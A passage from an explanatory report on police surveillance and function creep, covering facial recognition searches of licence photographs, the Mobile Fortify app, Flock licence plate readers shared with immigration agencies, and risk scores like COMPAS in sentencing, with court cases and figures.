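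The ruling binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, so it does not control the programmes in Los Angeles, New York, Texas or Florida. The majority also distinguished long-term tracking from short-term observation in public, which police have always been able to do. A drone that films one burglary for twenty minutes is much closer to short-term observation. Seven hours of filming over a single march probably is too, though the court did not decide whether such flights violate freedom of speech or assembly. The reasoning could matter more if a city kept video from thousands of flights and used software to search all of it for one person, because police could then reconstruct that person's movements over weeks without having set out to follow them.

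## Facial recognition: photographs collected for one purpose and searched for another

Video from a police drone mostly shows people officers cannot name. Facial recognition software can suggest a name if some agency already holds a labelled photograph of that person. Governments hold hundreds of millions of these photographs because people need licences to drive and passports to travel. If an agency lets police search its existing collection, they can gain a new power without buying a camera or approaching anyone.

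### How a search works

The software finds the face in a picture and lines it up using points such as the eyes and the tip of the nose. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Pictures of the same person should produce more similar lists than pictures of different people. The agency stores each template with a name. When an officer submits a new picture, the software computes its template and scores its similarity to each stored one. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a possible match.

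An airport gate that checks a traveller against their own passport makes one comparison. A detective searching with a still from a shop's camera may need millions of comparisons, and usually gets back a list of candidates, ranked by score, for an examiner to review. A live system compares every passing face with a watchlist and alerts officers when a score passes the threshold. The top candidate in a detective's search is whoever in the collection looks most like the picture, so the search can return one even if the culprit is not in the collection.

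Putting an existing collection of photographs to a new use takes little extra storage or labor. If a face template takes up two kilobytes, ten million of them fit into 20 gigabytes, which is less than the storage on most phones. The licensing office has already done the harder work of taking clear photographs of millions of people, checking their names and repeating the process every few years.

### Ten false alerts a day, or five hundred

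Suppose a live system with 1,000 people on its watchlist makes one false match for every 10,000 faces it scans. At 100,000 scans a day, it would give ten false alerts daily.

| Change | Faces scanned a day | False matches per face | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Five times as many scans from extra cameras | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| A watchlist of 10,000 | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
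| Both | 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 500 |

The software compares each face with every entry on the watchlist, so a longer list makes a false match more likely. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p* and the list has *N* entries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *p* when that product is small. Here *p* is about one in ten million. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.

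Longer lists also tend to make each alert less reliable. If the original system correctly spots 18 wanted people a day, 18 of its 28 alerts are right. If the 9,000 extra names add another 18 correct alerts, only 36 of 136 are right. Operators can raise the threshold to cut false alerts, but the system then misses more wanted people.

Facial recognition systems tend to produce more false matches when they search a larger watchlist. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. At one threshold, the system produced about one false match per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000, and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

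A detective's search has the same problem on a larger scale. If each comparison has a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, a search of 49 million photographs would put about five innocent people above the match threshold.

### Driver's licences

American states began using face matching on driver's licence photographs largely to catch people applying for a second licence under a false name. Police then asked for searches of their own. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a report from Georgetown University's law school, found that at least 26 states let police run or request such searches. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an FBI unit could request searches of licence photographs in 16 states in 2016 and in 21 by 2019. Between 2011 and 2019, the unit made more than 390,000 face searches, counting all the collections it used.

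Officials had a legal basis for this, because a 1994 federal privacy law lets licensing offices disclose photographs to police for their official work. But when Congress passed the law, an officer generally had to know whose photograph to ask for. A face search compares a picture of an unidentified person with the photographs of everyone who holds a licence. As with the Swedish telephone records that Naarttijärvi described, the technology changed what an old permission allowed.

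The searches also covered undocumented immigrants, who had particular reason to trust the licensing office in states that let them apply for permission to drive. In July 2019 the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported on records that the Georgetown researchers had obtained. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States, had requested face searches in three of these states, Utah, Vermont and Washington. Utah and Vermont carried out the searches.

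Vermont had forbidden its motor vehicle department to use biometrics to identify licence applicants since 2004, but the department introduced face matching in 2012 anyway. The law went unenforced until 2017, when the department suspended the program after the American Civil Liberties Union published records of the searches. The state's attorney general concluded that the program broke the law.

### Mobile Fortify: from the border to the street

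US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs travellers to check that they are the people named in their documents. It later built a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that runs pictures taken on any street through the same matching service, and gave ICE access to the app. A leaked email told ICE officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

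An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If nothing matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search a fingerprint database. The databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A match can return a name, a date of birth, possible citizenship status and family relationships. People cannot decline the scan, and CBP keeps every picture for 15 years, including pictures of citizens and pictures that matched nothing.

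The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies, says the app helps officers who would otherwise have to consult several systems with little information. That is a real difficulty, and a quick match could also spare someone a trip to a detention centre. But a match gives only a possible identity. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that two scans of one detained woman had returned two different names, both wrong.

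ICE started using the app before most of the usual checks were complete. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* quotes the privacy officers of both agencies, who found in February 2025 that the app required a full privacy assessment and a public notice. ICE instead cited a 2019 assessment of another database, which discussed biometrics only for people the agency already knew. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* dates ICE's first use of the app to 20 May 2025 and lists testing, the impact assessment and an appeal process as still "in progress". ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to *WIRED* reporting that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes.

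The White House budget office required agencies to stop using any high-impact AI system, a category that includes Mobile Fortify, if it lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS did not update its inventory until July, when it generally filled in the missing sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened to unfinished systems between April and July. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

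A September 2023 DHS directive that would have applied to these scans barred its agencies from using face recognition to target people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or for indiscriminate or wide-scale tracking. DHS withdrew the directive in mid-February 2025, according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three people who had observed immigration agents at work. If that is right, Mobile Fortify involved the loss of a safeguard as well as a change in where faces were scanned, and DHS made both changes without a public debate.

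DHS can argue that street scans fall within the approved scope. Its Automated Targeting System, which stores the pictures, operates under a public notice last revised in 2012. The notice mostly concerns travellers and cargo, but its permitted purposes include helping to enforce any law that DHS administers, including immigration law. The plaintiffs have a stronger case about citizens who were only watching. Federal privacy law generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise free speech, unless the records are pertinent to authorized law enforcement. It also requires 30 days' notice of a new use.

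In the lawsuit, filed in July 2026, EPIC alleges that a Border Patrol agent told one plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, that he had "facial recognition", and that DHS has punished observers by cancelling their access to faster airport screening. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from a separate case in Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's screening at the border. A photograph someone gave for travel could thus help an agent identify them at a protest, and the record of that protest could then affect their later travel.

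In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued over a large immigration operation in the city. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) included what it called a "Biometric Scanning Policy" among the practices it challenged. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November. She found the claims of future harm speculative because many agents had left before the suit began, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). She said she did not condone the government's conduct and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to try again. Because her decision concerned their right to sue, the court has not yet decided whether the scans are lawful.

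The group of users is also growing. In November 2025, CBP released a related app for local police who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. A tool described in a later privacy filing could reach more than 1,000 state and local agencies.

### Delhi: from missing children to protesters

Delhi's police acquired face-matching software in 2018, while the Delhi High Court was pressing them to trace missing children. That April they announced that a four-day trial had matched 2,930 of about 45,000 children living in care homes to missing-child records. But in August the police told the court that the software's accuracy was 2 per cent. In 2019 the ministry responsible for children put it below 1 per cent and said that the software could not reliably tell boys from girls.

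By then the police were using it for other purposes. In December 2019 the *Indian Express* reported that they had filmed protests, some of them against a new citizenship law, and used the images to screen the crowd entering a rally by the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Riots in the city two months later killed 53 people. The home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament in March 2020 that face-matching software had identified 1,922 people with the help of photographs from voter identity cards and driving licences, which had been collected for other reasons.

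The approval had not been extended to cover the riot investigation, although there were good reasons to investigate the riots with every lawful tool, and the software may work better on adults than on children, whose faces change quickly. When the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, asked under the right-to-information law what authorized the system, the police cited the missing-children case. They also said that they treated a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a positive match. An 80 per cent score does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance depends on the software, the quality of the picture and the size of the collection.

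Delhi fits the definition of function creep better than most cases. The police went from finding children to screening a political crowd without prior approval from the court or a legislature. Shah openly defended the new use in parliament only after the police had adopted it.

### New Orleans: a private network outside the ordinance

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as violent crime rose, the city council voted to let detectives request searches of still images in violent-crime cases. It required a supervisor's approval and regular reports to the council, and kept a ban on using the technology for general surveillance.

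The permitted searches achieved little at first. *Politico* obtained records of 15 searches made between October 2022 and August 2023. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong.

Officers had a faster option in Project NOLA, a non-profit organization run by a former police officer, which operates thousands of cameras on private property and had fitted more than 200 with facial recognition. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA's software had been comparing passers-by with a watchlist since early 2023 and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences. The police had left most of these arrests out of the reports they were required to give the council. In April 2025, after a captain raised concerns, the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the automatic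 alerts until she could be sure that they complied with the law.

The council had written its rules for cases in which a detective asks an official examiner about one picture. Project NOLA owned the cameras, kept the watchlist and ran the software, so the police could receive the results without the purchase, contract or request form that would normally bring a new system to the council's attention. Officers who acted on the alerts were still using facial recognition for live surveillance, which the ordinance appears to forbid, so this looks more like a direct breach than function creep. Some council members responded by proposing to legalize live alerts, which would at least have made the decision public.

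### What police gain

In 2018, New York police detectives submitted 7,024 requests for face searches, which led to 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests, according to an article by James O'Neill, then the police commissioner. He argued that the technology could also clear innocent suspects.

London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from 203 live deployments in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, only ten of them false. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was far lower than the one in 10,000 in the illustration above, and about 199 of every 200 alerts were correct. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though the number is too small to show much on its own.

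Live cameras can be especially useful when police are looking for someone dangerous. In May 2025, a month after New Orleans suspended its alerts, ten men escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA's cameras detected two of them in the French Quarter, and police caught one soon after.

The forces and operators collected most of these figures themselves, and arrests are a poor measure of what the software adds, because detectives would have found some of the same people through a witness or a telephone record. The London total also amounts to more than 3,000 faces scanned for each arrest. Whether that is justified depends partly on how serious the offences are and partly on what happens to everyone else's data. The London system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, whereas Mobile Fortify keeps their pictures for 15 years.

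### Bridges and the British rules

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras apparently scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest against an arms fair the following March. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that its data protection assessment was defective.

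The judges did not object to live scanning in itself and considered the two uses in the case proportionate. South Wales Police stopped its live deployments, rewrote its rules and resumed in 2022. The ruling is good evidence that a court can make a police force stop scanning, but it mainly changed how forces write the rules that permit it.

The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 permits live scanning at crime hotspots and places linked to missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be nearby. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that this still left officers free to scan in much of London. The High Court rejected their claim on 21 April 2026, finding that the rules on who, where and why, together with approval by senior officers,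 constrained individual discretion enough, however broad the power was (High Court of Justice, *Press Summary*, 2026).

The court refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, because it considered them irrelevant to the legal question. The claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thinks this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. A policy can therefore be clear enough to be lawful and still allow a great deal of scanning.

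Thompson's own experience shows how much can depend on the officers who receive an alert. In February 2024, before the new policy, the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The software was probably working as designed, since brothers often look alike.

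At the time of the ruling, England and Wales had no act of Parliament dedicated to police facial recognition. Forces relied on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and policies they wrote themselves. Until Parliament passes a dedicated law, a force that wants to scan more people can rewrite the policy that limits it, subject to the courts. The government began consulting on such a law in December 2025, and in January 2026 it announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to fifty. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal against the ruling was expected.

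### Detroit and the rule against arrest on a match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a shop theft of watches that he had not committed. A state police examiner had compared a blurry still from the shop's camera with Michigan's collection of about 49 million photographs, and one of the possible matches was Williams's old driver's licence photograph. The examiner's report included a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

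A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams. Her choice added little evidence for the match, because the software had chosen him for his resemblance to the man in that video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search. They also may not go straight from a search to a line-up and then make an arrest; they need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city had to train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, which makes it stronger than the warning on the examiner's report.

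The rule on line-ups addresses a mistake that Detroit police repeated even after the city tightened its policy in 2019. In February 2023, after a face search and a line-up, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The audit and the court's power to enforce the agreement make later breaches easier to find and correct, but they cannot by themselves show that detectives now look for better evidence.

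Evidence from other cities suggests that detectives often ignore a rule with no such enforcement. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* identified 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, treats matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. The department's officers arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

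In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's case against the detective (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The detective may still win at trial. But if other courts follow the ruling, an officer who treats a lead as proof could be personally liable, even in a city without an agreement like Detroit's.

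## Licence plate readers: searches made for other agencies

Federal immigration officers have their own app for scanning faces, Mobile Fortify, but for licence plates they have often relied on local police, who can search other towns' cameras as well as their own. The number of people who can have a town's cameras searched can keep growing even if the cameras and local rules stay exactly as the council approved them.

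### From a passing car to a shared record

Cameras from Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, photograph every vehicle that passes. Software records the plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack or a broken window in a central database. An officer can then look up where a plate has been photographed, or search for a type of car without knowing its plate.

Each customer's cameras form a "network". *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), describes the sharing options. A police department can keep its records to itself or share them with agencies it names, agencies within a set radius, the whole state or the whole country. Ticking one box turns on the national option. Sharing is useful because a stolen car can leave a small town in minutes.

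Flock has about 120,000 cameras, which scan about 20 billion plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told a Senate subcommittee that this is about 57 scans for each person in the country (*Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, 2026). He argued that the national network "crept up on us" because companies sold the cameras to one police department at a time, without any council having to vote on the network as a whole.

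### What councils heard

Flock Safety marketed the cameras to small towns mainly for fighting crimes such as carjacking and finding missing people. The council of Bel Aire, Kansas, received a company handout, *Flock's response to common concerns*, with the words "No sharing with 3rd parties" in a heading. Under that heading, Flock wrote only that it deleted data after 30 days by default, that the customer owned the data and that Flock never sold it. A council member could easily have concluded that the records would stay in town. Flock answered "slippery slope arguments" by saying that democratic authorization and good policies would prevent abuse.

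When Vice News asked in 2021 whether police could use the system for immigration enforcement, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said they could if state law allowed it, and added, "we would not be in a position to stop them". Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, points out that a town that shares its data nationally has given up much of the local choice Langley described.

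### A search for ICE

On 23 May 2025, someone at the sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, ran two searches covering roughly the previous day and entered "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. Those agencies had changed nothing and did not have to approve the searches. Washington law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement, and the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) concluded that the sheriff's office had almost certainly broken that law. The reason entered does not completely rule out a criminal case, because ICE also investigates crimes.

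404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that police around the country had made more than 4,000 lookups that included cameras in Danville, Illinois, and had a possible immigration purpose. The town's log of these lookups ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to Reason. Every lookup that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The log omits searches that did not include Danville, as The Barbed Wire (2025) noted. The total may also include some ordinary criminal cases, because 404 Media counted lookups with only a potential immigration focus.

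Many of these officers probably broke no rule of their own. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and that this help can include sharing Flock data. An officer in a state that encourages such help can search cameras in a state that forbids it. This is function creep for the town that owns the cameras, because outside searches have widened the cameras' purpose and the town's council may never have discussed them.

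Federal officers also searched the data directly. In June 2025, Langley said of data sharing, "It is a local decision." In August, journalists in Colorado found that the border agency, CBP, had searched data from police who had not meant to share it with federal agencies. Flock then disclosed a pilot programme with CBP. In Washington, UWCHR found searches by the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, in the logs of at least 17 agencies. Ten of them had not explicitly agreed to share data with the Border Patrol. The researchers could not tell whether those ten had ticked the box for national sharing or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access in some other way.

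Even a careful police chief might not have known how many camera networks the department's officers were searching. In Renton, the department's sharing report listed 91 organizations that shared their cameras with it, but its officers' searches had reached as many as 6,511 networks.

### Alert lists

Police can also set the cameras to watch for particular cars. The software compares each passing plate with "hotlists", including several from an FBI database, such as those for stolen vehicles and missing people. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) describes a list called "Immigration Violator" that only ICE may add names to. It covers people deported for serious crimes, but also people named in administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge.

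A department subscribes by selecting the list in a menu. Flock says the alert goes to the local department and not to ICE, though officers may stop the car or call ICE themselves. Officers never have to type a reason for an alert, because it does not begin with a search. Police in Sparks, Nevada, subscribed to the list while stating on their public web page that immigration enforcement was a prohibited use. EFF had answers from only 13 agencies when it published its findings, so nobody knows how common this is.

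### A state ban without a penalty

Since 2023, Illinois has barred agencies from sharing plate data for use in enforcing immigration law or other states' abortion laws. Before sharing data with police outside Illinois, an agency must get their written promise not to use it for either purpose. The law set no specific penalty for violations. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) counted 551 outside agencies with access to the data of 14 Illinois departments.

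The Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit in June 2025 after reports that Texas police had searched Illinois cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. In August he announced that CBP had obtained Illinois data and ordered Flock to cut off its access. Langley admitted that Flock had not created "distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users, and the company paused its federal pilot programmes nationwide. Flock rejected the finding that it had broken the law. Its spokesperson told the Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking. This is a fair point because the ban depends on the purpose of the sharing.

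Weeks later Giannoulias found that police in Forest Park had shared data with CBP through a Motorola system, so the problem was not limited to Flock. The ban did not prevent the access in either case, but it gave an official a basis for finding and stopping it.

### What officers typed

Flock requires a reason for every search, but until 2026 officers could type almost anything.

| Reason typed | Who searched | Whose log recorded it | Who made it public |
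|---|---|---|---|
| "ICE+ERO" (ICE's deportation branch) | Local police | Danville, Illinois | Anonymous researchers and 404 Media |
| "had an abortion, search for female" | Sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas | Prosser, Washington | 404 Media |
| "usbp" | US Border Patrol | Renton, Washington | UWCHR |
| "investigation" | US Border Patrol | Washington police departments | UWCHR |

The reason field did not stop any of these searches. It exposed the first three only because the officers had entered their real reasons, but the entry "investigation" could describe almost any police work.

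In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in states like Illinois. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that the tool would accept "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason for a search. Blocking a word can therefore make impermissible searches harder to detect, because officers can still run them by entering a different reason, and the log no longer shows the real one. Flock has since replaced the text box for reasons with a menu of crime categories. The ACLU objects that the menu simply gives officers a list of acceptable answers.

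Flock is also making case numbers compulsory, except in emergencies. This should help more than the menu, because an auditor can check whether the case exists and involves the car. But an officer helping ICE may well have a real case number.

### Who read the logs

Flock gives each customer two logs, one of searches by the customer's own officers and one of searches of the customer's cameras by outside agencies. Both logs list the user, the time, the plate and the reason for each search, but not what it found. When UWCHR requested the logs, the city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never generated either one, so "no records exist". Five other cities refused to release the log of outside searches, arguing that it was not a public record because they had not reviewed it.

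Reviewing the search logs would take a town a lot of work. Police around the country searched data from Syracuse, New York, 4.4 million times. If 5,000 agencies each ran 100 national searches a month, every town that shares its data nationally would receive 500,000 log entries a month, and a clerk who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 1,400 hours. The town could question a search but could not discipline the officer from another agency who ran it. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras, describes this problem in a South Carolina town that has civilian audits and software that flags odd searches.

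Outsiders therefore found most of the immigration searches, often by requesting public records. One exception was in Richmond, Virginia, where police learned in June 2025 that a federal firearms agency had used their data for immigration searches, and ended the agency's access. Software may also catch officers who search for personal reasons, such as stalking a former partner. The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* reported nearly 50 documented cases of misuse by officers. Flock says the tool it introduced in April 2026 to flag unusual searches has led to some arrests. The company says it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse.

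### Narrow sharing and early deletion

The police in Olympia and Mount Vernon and the sheriff's office in Kittitas County were the only agencies in UWCHR's sample with no documented exposure to Border Patrol or immigration searches. The researchers attribute this to the agencies sharing data only within Washington. The evidence is good for the two police departments, whose logs covered seven months in which officers elsewhere ran thousands of searches that would have reached them if they had shared nationally. It is weaker for Kittitas County, where the log covered one month and the researchers' own table shows some sharing outside the state.

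Limiting sharing to agencies within the state does not stop one of them from running a search for ICE. Lynnwood's sharing report listed no outside organizations, but its log still contained immigration-related searches. The limits also depend on the company applying the settings correctly. A Flock spokesperson told NPR that the company had never opted an agency into sharing that the agency had not chosen. However, NPR's *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025) notes in a correction that Flock had admitted to San Diego officials that it had mistakenly opened their police data to other California departments.

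Once a plate record is deleted, no agency can search for it, whatever reason it gives. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate records within minutes. Flock announced in August 2026 that it would cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but the change is automatic only for new police customers, and existing ones must ask for it. Deleting the original record does not delete what another agency has already found, because each agency decides how long to keep its search results.

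Contracts give customers less control over their data than the phrase "you own your data" implies. *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, from another campaign site, Have I Been Flocked, quotes a standard contract that grants Flock an "irrevocable, worldwide license" to use customer data. A town's most useful contract term may be its right to cancel. After records showed at least seven ICE searches, Evanston, Illinois, revoked access for police outside the state and then cancelled its contract. Flock reinstalled its cameras there anyway, and the city covered them.

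### What police gain

Police say the cameras have helped them find missing people and track suspects in violent crimes. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama said that in her state she had seen them help save people in danger, and had also seen abuse. An analysis published by Flock's representatives in 2024 found the system very effective at helping to solve crimes, but UWCHR calls that effectiveness disputed, citing three other studies. Counts of solved cases have the same weakness as the arrest figures for facial recognition.

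Searches can also mislead police. Lindsey Isaacs spent 13 days in jail in Florida over a fatal crash after a Flock camera three miles from the scene photographed her car, which was similar to the vehicle police were looking for.

This evidence does not settle who else should be able to search a town's cameras. A department could keep its alerts for stolen cars and share data with neighbouring towns while refusing national searches, but it would then give less help to a distant force looking for a murder suspect.

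### Cancellations and Congress

Austin decided in 2025 not to renew its contract. The council in Redmond, Washington, voted unanimously to turn its cameras off after the Border Patrol gained access to those in nearby Auburn, though Redmond's police chief said nobody had misused the city's own. *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 a tracker kept by the campaign group DeFlock listed more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras that year. That is a small number compared with the thousands of agencies on the network.

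The changes Flock announced that month require every police customer to use its misuse-detection tool by 1 January 2027. Customers will also be able to choose the offences for which outsiders may search their cameras. This could block immigration searches if officers state the offence honestly. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has led litigation over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide for themselves when to search.

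Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in August and held a hearing on 23 September 2026. He invited the heads of Flock and three competitors, but none testified. That week Britt and Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to attach oversight to federal funding for plate readers. Senator Ron Wyden had earlier written to Flock about searches that local police run for federal agencies.

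Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) reported that House members had introduced at least four bills on plate readers, and Hawley has since introduced one in the Senate. Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill would withhold some transport money from states that do not limit plate readers to tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people. Keith Self's bill would require federal agencies to get a warrant before using data from state or local Flock cameras, except in emergencies. ICE could get around such a rule by asking a local officer to run a search as a favour, unless the rule also covered searches made on a federal agency's behalf.

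## Risk scores used for decisions they were not built for

Developers of a criminal risk score choose what to predict, about whom and over how long a period with a particular decision in mind, so the score may be of little help with any other decision. A court or legislature can authorize a new use, but its approval does not make the score more informative. Records from licence plate readers depend far less on their original use, because they show when a car passed a camera, which means much the same to every agency that searches the records.

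### What a score measures

Developers build a risk score from the records of thousands of people whom courts or prisons have released. They count how many had a particular outcome within a set time, often two or three years. The outcome is usually a new arrest or, for scores that help judges decide on bail, a failure to appear in court. The developers then give weight to facts that were more common among people with that outcome, such as youth and a long arrest record. If police rearrested 60 of every 100 earlier people with a certain score, a new person with that score belongs to a group with a 60 per cent rearrest rate, but nobody can tell from the score whether police would rearrest that person. Arrests also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop, so the score partly measures policing.

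Researchers mostly judge a score by how well it ranks people. Their usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the predicted outcome, such as rearrest, scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reported 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN, the score that American federal prisons use. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted chance of rearrest would not change it.

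In an invented example, a probation office follows 200 people who have each served one year in prison. A score divides them into two equal groups.

| Group | Rearrests within two years, after one year in prison | The same, after three years in prison, if prison reforms people | The same, after three years in prison, if prison makes people worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (100 people) | 15 | 12 | 25 |
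| High score (100 people) | 60 | 45 | 70 |

The office knows only the first column of figures, but that is enough to decide who should get the 100 places on its intensive programme, which prevents one rearrest in five. Giving the places to the high-score group prevents 12 rearrests, and giving them to the low-score group prevents three. A judge choosing between a one-year and a three-year sentence needs to know which of the other two columns is true. The judge can't learn this from the score, because it is the same and ranks the two groups correctly in both cases.

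A longer sentence also keeps people away from the public while they serve it. Holding the high-score group for two more years would prevent the 60 rearrests during that time, but the other 40 people, who would not have been rearrested anyway, would together spend 80 extra years in prison. A judge also cannot learn from the score what punishment someone deserves. A shoplifter with ten previous arrests may score higher than someone who badly injured a stranger in a first offence.

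### COMPAS reaches the courtroom

Parole boards began using risk scores in the 1970s to decide whom to release early, according to *Punishing Risk* by the legal scholar Erin Collins (2018). In the 1990s, developers produced longer questionnaires to help prison and probation staff manage people already serving a sentence, on the principle that staff should focus treatment on those most likely to reoffend. One analysis that Collins cites found that correctional programmes cut reoffending by 19 per cent among high-risk people but raised it by 4 per cent among low-risk people, perhaps by exposing them to worse influences and disrupting their jobs.

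The company Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Its guide describes COMPAS as a tool to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from one to ten, for misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. The scores are relative, so an eight means a higher risk than most of a comparison group, not an 80 per cent chance of rearrest. A separate part of the COMPAS report lists the person's needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

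Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. The department also writes presentence reports, which give judges background on people awaiting sentence, and its staff began attaching COMPAS scores to these reports. Judges therefore got the scores without a separate purchase or a vote on a sentencing tool. Other states brought risk scores into sentencing more openly. Kentucky's legislature, for example, required judges to consider the results of a risk assessment.

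### The Loomis case

In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report showed high COMPAS scores on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

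The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that the assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk tools. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

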